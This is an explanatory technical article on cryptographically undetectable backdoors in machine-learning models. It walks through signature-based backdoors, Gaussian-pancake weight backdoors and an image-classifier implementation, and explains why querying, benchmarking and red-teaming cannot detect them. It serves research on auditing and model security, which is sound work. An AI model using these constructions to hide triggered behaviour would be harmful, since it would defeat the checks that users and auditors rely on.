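# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors and the limits of auditing published model weights

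## What does it mean for a backdoor to be undetectable?

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm sets using example data. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism, planted by the trainer, that changes the model's output on specially prepared inputs. The trigger is the change that turns an ordinary input into a prepared one, and the backdoor key is the secret that lets someone compute triggers.

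For years, research on backdoors mostly consisted of one group publishing a detection tool and another publishing a backdoor that evaded it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave a cryptographic definition of an undetectable backdoor as one that escapes every practical test, including tests that nobody has invented yet. They also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that such backdoors exist for some kinds of model.

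Goldwasser and colleagues use the example of a bank that pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests the delivered model on held-out data, meaning labelled cases not used in training, and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has planted a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the least significant bits of the requested amount. Snoogle sells this to customers as a "profile-cleaning" service. The researchers ask whether any test available to the bank could reveal the backdoor.

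The same problem arises when someone releases a model's weights for anyone to download. In this case, the publisher is the party that trained and released the model, and an auditor is anyone who examines it for tampering. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that any third party can publish without restriction on Hugging Face, a public model repository. The user has to judge the model from the delivered weights.

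A digital signature on a model file lets users detect whether an attacker swapped the file after it left the publisher. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a tool that lets publishers sign models during training and lets users check the signature each time they use the model. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, this check confirms that the model is exactly what its creators intended. It does not protect users from a dishonest publisher, because a model that the publisher itself backdoored and signed will still pass.

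Accuracy tests do not help much either. Suppose triggered inputs make up one in 2^100 of the ordinary cases from which a held-out test set is drawn. A bank that tests the model on a million applications then has less than one chance in 10^24 of including a triggered input, and the chance would still be negligible with a test set a thousand times larger. Inputs this rare also barely affect the model's average accuracy. An undetectable backdoor must be limited to such inputs, because if honest training yields accurate models, backdoored training must do so too.

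### The formal definition

Training algorithms usually draw the initial weights at random (random initialisation) and may also shuffle the data, so two honest runs on the same data end in different weights. Honest training therefore produces a probability distribution over possible models, and an auditor has no single correct model to compare a download with.

Goldwasser and colleagues write **Train** for the honest algorithm. A backdoor, in their definition, is a pair of efficient algorithms:

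- **Backdoor** draws on the same data distribution as Train and returns a model h′ together with a backdoor key bk.
- **Activate** takes an ordinary input x and the key bk, and returns a new input x′ such that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h′(x′) = −h′(x).

Here the model's two possible answers are +1 and −1, ‖·‖ is some measure of distance between inputs, and γ is the maximum size of the trigger. If the model instead outputs a number between −1 and 1, the key holder also picks a target, +1 or −1, and Activate has to bring the output within β of it. Train and Backdoor also take a number n, the security parameter. Breaking the scheme should become rapidly harder as n grows.

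The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, the models Backdoor produces are indistinguishable from the models Train produces. The definition compares the two algorithms' distributions over models. A particular list of weights might in principle have come from either algorithm, and the auditor must guess which. An algorithm that makes this guess is called a distinguisher.

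### A distinguishing game with numbers

A referee flips a fair coin, runs Train on heads or Backdoor on tails, and gives the resulting model to a distinguisher, which answers "honest" or "backdoored". The distinguisher may have a full description of Backdoor, as Choudhary and colleagues assume their defender does, but it doesn't have the random choices made during planting or the trigger.

The distinguishing advantage is the rate at which the distinguisher labels backdoored models "backdoored", minus the rate at which it gives honest models that label. (The formal definitions take the absolute value, since reversing the answers of a reliably wrong distinguisher makes it reliably right.) With a fair coin, this difference equals 2p − 1, where p is the probability of a correct guess. In a thousand rounds with 500 models of each kind, three distinguishers might score as follows.

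| Advantage | "Backdoored" answers on 500 backdoored models | "Backdoored" answers on 500 honest models | Correct guesses out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 250 | 200 | 550 |
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |

The distinguisher with advantage 0 raises many alarms, but they carry no information about whether a model has a backdoor. The distinguisher with advantage 0.1 provides some information, but too little to be of much use on a single file. If one published model in a hundred has a backdoor, an alarm from this distinguisher raises the probability that the flagged model has one from 1% to about 1.25%. A distinguisher with advantage 1 classifies every model correctly.

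Choudhary and colleagues designed their own backdoors for image classifiers and tested three published detectors on them (Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN). The detectors' mean advantage was 0.12, which corresponds to 56% correct guesses. This result covers only three detectors, whereas a proof of undetectability has to cover every efficient detector.

An auditor who can obtain many independent models from the same source can combine small advantages. Suppose 400 models are either all honest or all backdoored. The middle distinguisher in the table will flag about 160 of them if they are honest and about 200 if they are backdoored. An auditor who concludes that they are backdoored when more than 180 are flagged will be wrong only about 2% of the time. Someone who has downloaded only one model cannot do this, because repeating the test on the same weights gives no new evidence about where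 they came from.

### Efficient tests and negligible advantages

In cryptography, an algorithm is efficient if it runs in probabilistic polynomial time, meaning that it may use random choices and its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. Trying every possible key is not efficient in this sense. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and a machine that checked a trillion of them per second would need about 10^19 years to try them all.

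An advantage is negligible if, for every polynomial in n, it falls below one divided by that polynomial once n is large enough. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) gives 1/2^n as an example of a negligible function and 1/n^10 as an example of one that is not negligible.

Cryptographic definitions need both allowances. Course notes from Boston University explain that even a trivially fast attack on encryption can achieve a non-zero advantage, so a definition that required exactly zero would rule out every encryption scheme. Similarly, an auditor looking for a backdoor can guess a key at random, try it, and very occasionally be right. The notes also distinguish this asymptotic definition from a concrete one, in which no algorithm running for time t has an advantage above ε. An asymptotic theorem guarantees that detection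 becomes infeasible as n grows, but it doesn't establish how many hours detection would take on a network of a given size, which matters to anyone holding an actual model.

Definitions also differ in how small the distinguisher's advantage must be. Goldwasser and colleagues require it to be negligible, while Choudhary and colleagues require only that it shrink towards zero as the network gets wider, a condition that 1/√n would meet.

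### Computational and statistical indistinguishability

Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart, even if they are very different. Consider a program that stretches 100 random bits into 200 bits that appear random. It can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^200 possible strings. Someone with unlimited time could list all its outputs and check whether a given string is among them; a truly random string would be on the list with probability at most 1 in 2^100. If the program is a good one, no fast test can distinguish its outputs from random strings nearly as well, so the security depends entirely on the observer's limited computing power.

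Statistical indistinguishability is a stronger property because the distributions themselves nearly coincide, so unlimited computation does not help to tell them apart. The usual measure is the total variation distance, which Karpman (2023), in *A short introduction to provable security in symmetric cryptography*, writes as ½ Σ |U(x) − R(x)|, summed over every possible outcome x of the distributions U and R. It equals the largest advantage any distinguisher can reach, however powerful. At a distance of 0.01, the best possible test guesses right 50.5% of the time.

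The 2022 backdoors are computationally undetectable. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, achieve statistical undetectability for a restricted class of networks. If the distance between their honest and backdoored models is ε and the honest model classifies images with 99% accuracy, the backdoored model's accuracy is at least 99% − ε.

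### Proof by reduction

Nobody can currently prove outright that every efficient algorithm fails at a task of this kind. Cryptographers instead prove that if an efficient distinguisher existed, it would also solve another problem that specialists believe is intractable.

Suppose the hard problem is to decide whether a batch of numbers is pure noise or noise with a faint pattern in it. The proof shows how to build a model from the batch so that pure noise yields an honest model and patterned noise yields a backdoored one. Anyone with a distinguisher for models can then attack the hard problem by building the model, running the distinguisher on it and copying its answer. An advantage of 0.1 on models becomes an advantage of 0.1 on the hard problem. So if no efficient algorithm has such an advantage on the hard problem, no efficient distinguisher can have it on models.

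Goldwasser and colleagues rely on two problems for their strongest results. The first is finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers also relies on the hardness of lattice problems. The second is the planted clique problem, which involves finding a group of mutually connected nodes that someone has hidden in a random network.

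In Bogdanov and colleagues' models, the key holder can turn any input into a different one with almost the same output. A short reduction shows that nobody else can efficiently find even one such pair. The model multiplies an input x, a list of whole numbers, by a matrix **A** of random numbers and passes the result to the rest of the network, g.

1. Suppose an efficient attacker, given the whole model, finds two different inputs x₁ and x₂ whose outputs lie within δ of each other.
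2. By assumption g never shrinks a distance by more than a fixed factor α, so **A**x₁ and **A**x₂ lie within δ/α of each other.
3. Multiplication by a matrix is linear. Hence **A**(x₁ − x₂) lies within δ/α of zero, and x₁ − x₂ is a non-zero list of whole numbers of limited size.
4. Finding such a list for a random matrix is a problem that earlier work ties to the hardness of lattice problems. If those are hard and δ is small enough, the attacker cannot exist.

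The attacker saw a matrix with a backdoor, whereas step 4 concerns a purely random one. Because the two distributions are close, an attacker who succeeds with probability 1/n^C on backdoored matrices succeeds with probability of roughly 1/n^(2C) or more on random ones. That is still not negligible, so the argument holds.

A reduction shows that detecting the backdoor is at least as hard as solving some other problem, so it guarantees undetectability only if that problem is hard. An efficient algorithm for lattice problems would invalidate these guarantees and break much of modern cryptography.

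### The reference distribution

Undetectability is always relative to a stated honest training algorithm. The proof compares backdoored models with the distribution of honest models that this algorithm produces, called the reference distribution. Much of the disagreement over what these theorems mean in practice is about whether the reference distribution is a reasonable one. If all the honest models in a proof contained a block with no explained purpose, a backdoor could hide in that block and the theorem would still be true, but an auditor would still want to know what the block was for.

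Bogdanov and colleagues raise roughly this objection to the work of Kalavasis and colleagues, whose honest models must themselves contain obfuscated circuits, which are programs scrambled to hide how they work. The objection applies less to the work of Goldwasser and colleagues, because one of their reference algorithms, random Fourier features, is a learning method that other researchers proposed in 2007 for ordinary purposes.

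When a network has already been trained, nobody can write down the distribution its weights came from. Choudhary and colleagues therefore construct a reference by adding calibrated random noise to the weights of a clean network, and they show that under certain conditions the noisy networks classify every input as the original does. They consider this artificial choice harmless, because any sound detector has to judge a model clean if it behaves exactly like a clean one.

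This holds for an auditor who wants to judge the model's behaviour. But an auditor may also ask whether the weights look like they came from the training run that the publisher describes. Noise with no stated purpose would then be a clue, and the theorem does not rule out a test for it.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Ordinary models also make mistakes that an attacker can provoke. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong, and an attacker can find one without knowing a secret. Such inputs are hard to avoid in high dimensions. *Backdoors in ML Models*, lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), gives the standard argument for inputs that are strings of n random bits. If a classifier errs on even 1% of all strings, then almost every string is within a few multiples of √n bit flips of an error. For 10,000-bit inputs, the inequality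 used in the notes implies that more than 98% of strings are within 300 flips of an error. The argument does not extend to every input, and it assumes that the bits are independent, which the pixels of a photograph are not.

Unlike a natural adversarial example, a backdoor requires a key to activate. The key works on every input the backdoor covers, and the change to the input can be much smaller. For inputs with d coordinates, Goldwasser and colleagues need a change of about d^ε, for any small ε > 0, compared with about √d for natural adversarial examples. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.2, these are about 6 and 100, ignoring constant factors.

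Even if a training algorithm guarantees perfectly robust models, meaning models with no adversarial examples, a backdoor can also be planted in one of them. The backdoored version has an adversarial example next to every input, and no efficient test can tell the two models apart. An efficient procedure that certified robust models and rejected fragile ones would tell them apart, so no such procedure can exist where an undetectable backdoor does.

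An undetectable backdoor may give the key holder no advantage over outsiders. The 2022 paper did not examine whether an outsider could match the key holder's power by other means. Bogdanov and colleagues propose measuring a backdoor's strength by comparing how much the key holder can change the output with how much an efficient attacker without the key can. They report that one of the 2022 constructions has a strength below one, which means that an outsider can change the output more than the key holder can.

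### Non-replicable backdoors

A customer who has bought a few cleaned profiles from Snoogle could threaten its business by working out how the cleaning is done. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone without the key make new ones.

The formal definition of non-replicability compares two attackers who both hold the model. Only the first can also submit inputs of its choice and receive their triggered versions. Each tries to produce two nearby inputs on which the model gives different answers. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker of the first kind, some efficient attacker of the second kind succeeds with the same probability, up to a negligible difference. The first attacker may not reuse a triggered input it has received, because it could otherwise win by pairing that input with an ordinary one nearby.

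Goldwasser and colleagues made the definition comparative because a model may have natural adversarial examples, which anybody can find. The lecture notes use a simpler version, in which nobody without the key can find a suitable x′. A model with easily found natural adversarial examples fails that condition regardless of its backdoor.

An undetectable backdoor can still be replicable. In the 2022 constructions that stay undetectable even to someone who inspects the weights, Activate adds the same secret vector to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after activation can recover the key by subtraction.

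### What the auditor gets to see

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, and a backdoor may be undetectable at one level and plain at the next.

An auditor with access only to statistics learns averages over the data, such as the model's error rate. A backdoor is undetectable at this level if no average in a specified set differs by more than ε between honest and backdoored models. An auditor with query access submits inputs and sees the outputs, as a customer of an online service does. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient distinguisher succeeds with query access. It is white-box undetectable if none succeeds even with the model's full description, which includes the architecture and every weight. "Black-box" and "white-box" describe the auditor's access here, though in security research they often describe the attacker's.

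White-box undetectability implies the other two, because an auditor who holds the weights can run any query, and one who can run queries on sample data can estimate the averages. It is also the only one of the three that covers an auditor who inspects the published weights. The most general construction from 2022 adds a digital-signature check to any model. It is black-box undetectable, but someone who reads the weights may find the check. The 2022 work achieved white-box undetectability only for particular networks with one hidden layer, where the publisher hides a pattern in the random weights.

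## Why can querying a model fail to reveal a backdoor?

Goldwasser and colleagues backdoor an arbitrary model by leaving it as it is and adding a small circuit beside it. The circuit checks every input for a property that almost no input has by accident. If an input has the property, the circuit replaces the model's output with one that the key holder chose. Otherwise it passes the original output through unchanged. Someone who only submits inputs and reads outputs will therefore see only the original model's outputs, unless one of the inputs happens to have the property.

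### A backdoor made from a checksum

A simplified version of the construction uses no cryptography. The publisher splits the input's coordinates into n blocks of nearly equal size and draws a secret string v of n random bits. Each non-negative coordinate counts as 1 and each negative coordinate as 0. A block's parity is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The check succeeds if the parity of every block i equals the secret bit vᵢ.

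One coordinate, x_out, carries the answer that the key holder wants. When the check succeeds, the backdoored network outputs the sign of x_out.

Suppose the input has 12 coordinates in 3 blocks, the secret string is 0, 1, 0, and x_out is the fourth coordinate. The key holder wants the output to be +1.

| Block | Original input | Parity | Required parity | Altered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, −0.3, 0.5, −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 |
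| 2 | 0.2, 0.7, −0.4, 0.1 | 1 | 1 | unchanged |
| 3 | −0.6, −0.2, 0.9, −0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.6, 0.2, 0.9, −0.5 |

The key holder first makes x_out positive. This makes the parity of block 1 wrong, so the key holder corrects it by flipping the sign of −0.3. Block 2 already has the right parity, and block 3 needs one flip, which brings the total to three changes. With n blocks, the key holder never needs more than n + 1 changes, one for x_out and one for each block. Only signs change, so the key holder can keep the alteration small by flipping the coordinate nearest to zero in each block.

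For any fixed input, each parity matches a random secret bit with probability ½, so with n blocks the input passes the whole check by accident with probability 2^−n. With three blocks this is 1 in 8, and a tester would soon notice. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a value such as n = 2048, which lowers the probability to about 1 in 10^616. The key holder then changes at most 2,049 coordinates, about 1.4% of the 150,528 in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image.

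Choosing inputs cleverly does not help the tester. Until an input passes the check, the backdoored network gives the same outputs as the original, so the tester learns only that the parity patterns tried so far are wrong. After m queries, the probability that any input has passed the check is at most m/2^n, however much computing power the tester has.

This version has two weaknesses. Anyone who reads the network can find v and use the backdoor, and anyone who knows how the coordinates are grouped can compute v from the parities of a single triggered input. To fix the second weakness and part of the first, the publisher needs a check that the network can perform without containing the secret needed to pass it.

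### Digital signatures

A digital signature scheme provides such a check. It consists of three algorithms:

- **Gen** produces a secret signing key sk and a verification key vk, which the signer can publish.
- **Sign** takes sk and a message m and returns a signature σ.
- **Verify** takes vk, m and σ, and accepts or rejects.

*Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models* (van Harskamp, 2025) uses the RSA scheme, in which verifying a signature is easy but producing one is hard without a secret exponent. In an example with very small numbers, the signer picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, together with the exponent 3. The signer then uses the primes to compute the secret exponent, 7, which reverses the effect of the exponent 3. The signature on the message 4 is the remainder when 4^7 is divided by 33, which is 16. Anyone can verify it by dividing 16^3 by 33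 and checking that the remainder is 4. An outsider who can factor 33 can also compute the secret exponent, but no known method can factor a product of many hundreds of digits in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

In practice, signers first pass the message through a hash function, which scrambles it into a short string. Without this step, an outsider could pick a signature, such as 16, and then compute the message it signs.

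A scheme is strongly unforgeable if no efficient attacker can produce a new valid message-signature pair, except with negligible probability. The attacker holds vk and may request signatures on any messages. A different signature on an already signed message also counts as a new pair.

The backdoor places the signature in the input and the verification key in the model, unlike the signing of model files.

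### The signature backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues treat an input of d bits as three pieces, x = (w, y, σ). The last n bits are a possible signature σ, y is a single bit, and w is everything else. The backdoored model h′ computes

h′(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise,

where h is the honestly trained model. The backdoor key is sk. To activate the backdoor, the key holder sets y to 0 for an output of +1 or to 1 for an output of −1, signs (w, y), and writes the signature over the last n bits. At most n + 1 bits change, so the altered input lies within a Euclidean distance of √(n + 1) of the original. In the loan example, the signature would occupy the least important digits of the application.

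The signature has to cover y as well as w, because otherwise anyone who saw one triggered input could flip y and obtain the opposite output. Van Harskamp avoided a separate output character in his text model for this reason.

Theorem 5.4 of the 2022 paper states that if strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist, then every training procedure Train has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The proof shows that anyone who could detect the backdoor by querying the model, or replicate it, could also forge a signature.

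The argument for black-box undetectability, written out in steps, is as follows.

1. Suppose an efficient distinguisher with query access has advantage ε.
2. The honest and backdoored models give the same output on every input that lacks a valid signature. The distinguisher can therefore behave differently on the two models only if it submits a validly signed input, and it must do this with probability at least ε.
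3. A would-be forger who holds only vk can train an honest model, add the verification circuit, and run the distinguisher on the result.
4. The forger applies Verify to each query and keeps the first one that passes. This produces a forgery with probability at least ε.
5. If the scheme is unforgeable, ε must be negligible.

The forger in step 3 knows every detail of the backdoored model, so the same reasoning applies to an auditor who reads all the weights. The auditor may recognise the verification circuit and copy out vk, but cannot efficiently find an input on which h′ and h differ, because that input would contain a forged signature. This is true even if the auditor has a trusted copy of h for comparison.

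### Why triggered inputs do not help outsiders

The definition of non-replicability compares a customer, who can request triggered inputs but not reuse them, with a stranger, who has only the model. The proof shows that the stranger can find two nearby inputs that get different answers from the model about as often as the customer can.

1. The customer's pair almost certainly contains no valid signature, since any new one would be a forgery.
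2. The stranger generates a fresh pair of keys, sk′ and vk′, and puts vk′ in place of vk in a copy of the model.
3. The stranger runs the customer's method on this copy. Whenever the method requests a triggered input, the stranger makes one using sk′.
4. The method eventually returns a pair of inputs. By the reasoning in step 1, neither of them contains a valid signature, so the different answers come from h alone. The pair therefore works on the original model as well.

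Seeing triggered inputs does not help a customer make new ones. A borrower who bought a hundred "cleaned" profiles from Snoogle, each altered to trigger the backdoor, still could not clean a neighbour's profile.

### Why the construction needs so little

Theorem 5.4 assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Bogdanov and colleagues call this the minimal cryptographic assumption. The 2022 backdoors that hide in the weights require a stronger assumption, that a particular lattice or graph problem is hard.

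A scheme for signing a single bit shows how to build signatures from one-way functions. The signer picks two random secrets, a₀ and a₁, and publishes f(a₀) and f(a₁), where f is one-way. The signer reveals a₀ to sign 0 or a₁ to sign 1. Anyone can check the revealed secret by applying f to it, but forging a signature on the other bit requires reversing f. Schemes that sign many long messages are more complicated, but cryptographers proved around 1990 that any one-way function is enough to build them.

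The construction also works for any model, because it does not depend on how h computes its answers. It requires only that inputs be longer than n + 1 bits, so the publisher needs neither the training data nor any further training. If h is a neural network, the circuit can be one too, since networks of threshold units can compute anything that circuits of logic gates can.

The circuit also doesn't have to make the network noticeably deeper. The publisher can lengthen each signature to include a transcript of the whole verification. The circuit then checks every step in parallel, reading only a few bits for each, and accepts if all the steps are correct. For certain lattice-based schemes, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a verification network with four layers, so adding it to a model that already has at least four layers does not increase the depth.

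### What benchmarks and red-teaming cannot exclude

A benchmark runs a model on test cases, while red-teamers search for inputs that make it misbehave. Both can find behaviour that is merely uncommon. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many random test cases are needed when a fraction ε of them trigger a hidden behaviour. The first hit takes 1/ε cases on average, and a 95% chance of a hit requires ln(20)/ε cases. If one case in a thousand triggers the behaviour, these numbers are 1,000 and 2,996.

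Random testing has almost no chance of finding a signature backdoor. In van Harskamp's model, with 1,024-bit RSA signatures, a random string has about a 2^−1024 chance of being the right signature for a given message. By the same formula, a 95% chance of triggering the backdoor would require more than 10^308 test cases.

Red-teamers usually take an input that came close to working and improve it, but a signature with one wrong bit has the same effect as no signature, so testers get no partial success to build on. Srivastava also considers testers who choose each query based on earlier answers. If a suitably random hash function determines which inputs are triggers, m such queries find a trigger with probability at most mε. For signature backdoors, the corresponding limit comes from the difficulty of forging a signature. A tester who could submit every possible input would find the backdoor,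 but an efficient tester has only a negligible chance of finding it.

Benchmark scores are a fair guide to ordinary inputs, but they don't bound how often the model will fail once someone with the key chooses the inputs. Suppose every triggered input causes a failure, and triggered inputs will make up 20% of real use, but the expected number in the whole test is at most 1/6. Srivastava's bound then implies that any estimate of the failure rate from the tests will be wrong by at least 4 percentage points on average for at least one of the two models, safe or backdoored. This is a cautious lower bound. A tester who saw no difference between the models and always answered 10% would be wrong by 10 points for both.

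### An implementation for image classifiers

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) implements the signature backdoor for image classifiers. The system combines a standard network, ResNet-18, with a separate program that verifies signatures. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker writes a short message and its signature into the least significant bits of pixels at fixed positions, which makes no visible difference to the image. The message includes the image's correct label. The program extracts the message and signature from each incoming image and, if the signature is valid, changes the network's scores so that a wrong label scores highest.

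The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and ImageNet, a set of larger photographs. They used Ed25519, a common signature scheme with 64-byte signatures, and Dilithium2, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and has 2,420-byte signatures. A Dilithium2 signature is too long for a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 3,072 colour values.

| Images | Scheme | Accuracy of the clean model | Signature in the wrong place | Valid signature |
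|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ed25519 | 92.26% | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet | Ed25519 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |
| ImageNet | Dilithium2 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |

The unchanged accuracy on untriggered images is expected, because the classifier itself is untouched. The experiment shows that a signature can be hidden invisibly in an ordinary photograph, but also that a single wrong pixel disables the trigger. Ngo and colleagues assume that the attacker's image reaches the system unprocessed, and resizing or compressing it would probably destroy the signature. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using error-correcting codes to make such a trigger less brittle.

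The extra work also takes time. With Dilithium2 on ImageNet images, extracting the message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as running ResNet-18, though the ratio was lower for larger networks. The researchers timed only triggered images, but the algorithm looks for a signature in every image, so ordinary images should be slower too. The definition of black-box undetectability covers only the model's outputs. A customer who also measured response times, and knew how fast the classifier should be, might well notice this version of the backdoor.

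### Can an auditor see the circuit?

The main objection to the signature backdoor is that an auditor with the weights can look for the circuit. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), white-box inspection will easily find it. Van Harskamp says much the same about his own RSA version, and Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to hide the circuit from someone who reads the model.

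The objection is decisive for a small model. It is also decisive when the check is a separate program, as in the system Ngo and colleagues built, because anyone who downloads the model can see that it comes with unexplained code. To avoid this, a publisher would have to build the check into the weights.

Such a circuit would be much harder to spot in a network with billions of weights, because nobody can say what most of those weights do and the circuit can be small. The verification key in a second version that van Harskamp built has 294,912 entries, which is about 0.03% of the number of weights in a billion-weight model.

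An auditor can notice that a component is out of place without understanding the rest of the network. Verification works with exact bits, so a circuit built by hand is likely to contain sharp thresholds and repeated values that training rarely produces. Its final unit also stays at "reject" on every test input. An auditor could search for both signs automatically, but the second would raise false alarms because trained networks also have inactive units.

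The publisher can respond by disguising the circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues expect their lattice-based networks to look more natural than a general verification circuit, but they could not prove that an auditor would fail to recognise them. Van Harskamp's second version uses a signature scheme made up almost entirely of matrix operations and a hash function built as a neural network. The original text model processed a batch of sentence pairs in 0.49 seconds and the plain RSA version in 0.46, but the disguised version took 3.24 seconds, including 2.22 for the hash network. The disguise was also incomplete, because it needed a multiplication table with 65,536 entries and a custom routine for combining bits, neither of which belongs in an ordinary language model.

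Theorem 5.4 does not establish whether attackers can keep the circuit hidden from auditors. A disguise that defeats today's tools may fail against a tool designed to find it, and the cryptographic definition was meant to end this cycle of new disguises and new tools. Program obfuscation could provably hide the circuit, but Choudhary and colleagues consider it impractical.

Even an auditor who finds a verification circuit may not be able to show from the circuit alone that the publisher meant harm. Ngo and colleagues propose using the same mechanism as a watermark, which lets a model's owner prove that a copy was stolen. Like the backdoor, their watermark overrides the model's output when it receives a valid signature, so a publisher could describe a backdoor as a watermark.

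## How can a backdoor escape someone who reads every weight?

The signature backdoor adds a component that an honest model lacks, so an auditor with the weights can look for it. In two other constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, the backdoored network has the same layers and the same number of weights as an honest one. The publisher trains it on honest data with the honest algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm starts from.

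The honest algorithm draws its random weights from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The publisher instead draws them from a distribution that contains a secret pattern but that no efficient test can distinguish from the bell curve. Running the rest of the honest algorithm on these weights produces a model that looks honestly trained.

### Random Fourier Features

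Rahimi and Recht introduced Random Fourier Features in 2007 as a cheap approximation to kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to known examples. The network has one hidden layer of m units, called features. Feature i has a vector gᵢ of random weights, one for each of the d input coordinates, and a random phase bᵢ between 0 and 1. For an input x it computes

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

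where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The network's answer is the sign of a weighted sum of the features:

h(x) = sign(w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x)).

The algorithm draws every entry of every gᵢ from the standard Gaussian distribution and never changes it. Training sets only the output weights w and can use any fitting method, including methods that certify the resulting linear classifier as robust. An auditor who inspects an honest model of this kind therefore expects a large table of random numbers.

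### Gaussian pancakes

To plant the backdoor, the publisher picks a secret vector s with k non-zero coordinates and scales it to length 2√k (about 6.3 for k = 10). The publisher then chooses each gᵢ at random, subject to ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ being very close to a whole number plus one half, such as 3.5 or −1.5.

For an honest gᵢ, this inner product has a standard deviation of 6.3, and its fractional part is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For a backdoored gᵢ, the fractional part is always close to 0.5. In every direction perpendicular to s, the backdoored vectors are ordinary Gaussian vectors.

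The backdoored vectors cluster in thin parallel layers stacked along s, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". With k = 10, neighbouring layers are 0.16 apart, while the whole bell curve has a standard deviation of 1.

Anyone who knows s can reveal the layers by computing the inner products. Without s, an auditor has to guess a direction very close to it. Along a direction only 8 degrees away from s, the random spread in the other directions blurs the layers until the remaining ripple in the bell curve is less than one part in a million. A wrong guess reveals almost nothing about how to improve it, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with k.

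The usual statistical tools do not help either. Spectral methods look for directions in which the data vary unusually much or little, but the layers are so close together that the variance along s is almost exactly 1, the same as in every other direction. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that any algorithm relying only on averages over the data needs more than polynomial effort to solve closely related problems.

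The evidence that no other efficient method works comes from the Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) problem, which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), in which y is a Gaussian vector and z is a number between 0 and 1, and has to distinguish two cases. In one case, z is random and independent of y. In the other, z is the fractional part of ⟨y, s⟩ plus a little noise, where s is a secret vector shared by all the pairs.

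### How the secret vector flips the answer

The key holder activates the backdoor by adding s to the input. Write the inner product of s with one feature's weights as ⟨g, s⟩ = j + ½ + e, where j is a whole number and e is a tiny error. Then

cos(2π(⟨g, x + s⟩ + b))
= cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) + 2πj + π + 2πe)
= −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b + e)).

The term 2πj is a number of full turns, so it leaves a cosine unchanged, while the term π is a half turn and reverses its sign. Every feature therefore changes sign, apart from the tiny error.

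Suppose that ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1 for one feature. The feature's value is then cos(0.2π), or 0.809. If ⟨g, s⟩ is 3.5, activating the backdoor raises the sum to 3.6 and changes the feature's value to cos(7.2π), or −0.809. The table adds two more features.

| Feature | ⟨g, x⟩ + b | Value | ⟨g, s⟩ | Value after adding s | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.809 | 3.5 | −0.809 | 0.6 |
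| 2 | 0.30 | −0.309 | −1.5 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.45 | −0.951 | 0.5 | 0.951 | 0.3 |

Activating the backdoor changes the weighted sum from 0.355 to −0.355, so the answer changes from +1 to −1. Reversing the sign of every feature reverses the sign of the sum, whatever output weights the training produces, so the publisher doesn't need to alter the training.

The errors matter a little. If ⟨g, s⟩ were 3.51 instead of 3.5, the first feature would become −0.771 instead of −0.809. When the vector of output weights has length 1, such errors change the weighted sum by at most about √m times the largest single error. The flip is certain only if this change is smaller than the margin, the distance of the weighted sum from zero. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the margin is never extremely small, and note that an attacker could flip inputs very near the boundary by ordinary means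 anyway.

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a variant in which ⟨g, s⟩ is close to a whole number. Adding s to an input then shifts each cosine by almost exactly a whole number of periods, which leaves the output almost unchanged. The key holder can therefore change an input greatly without changing the model's answer.

### Theorem 6.3 and the lattice problems behind it

Theorem 6.3 of the 2022 paper applies to any data distribution and any constant c. Under the margin assumption, activating the backdoor changes at most d^(1/c) coordinates of the input and moves it a Euclidean distance of 2d^(1/2c). The backdoor is white-box undetectable if at least one of two lattice problems is hard for quantum computers.

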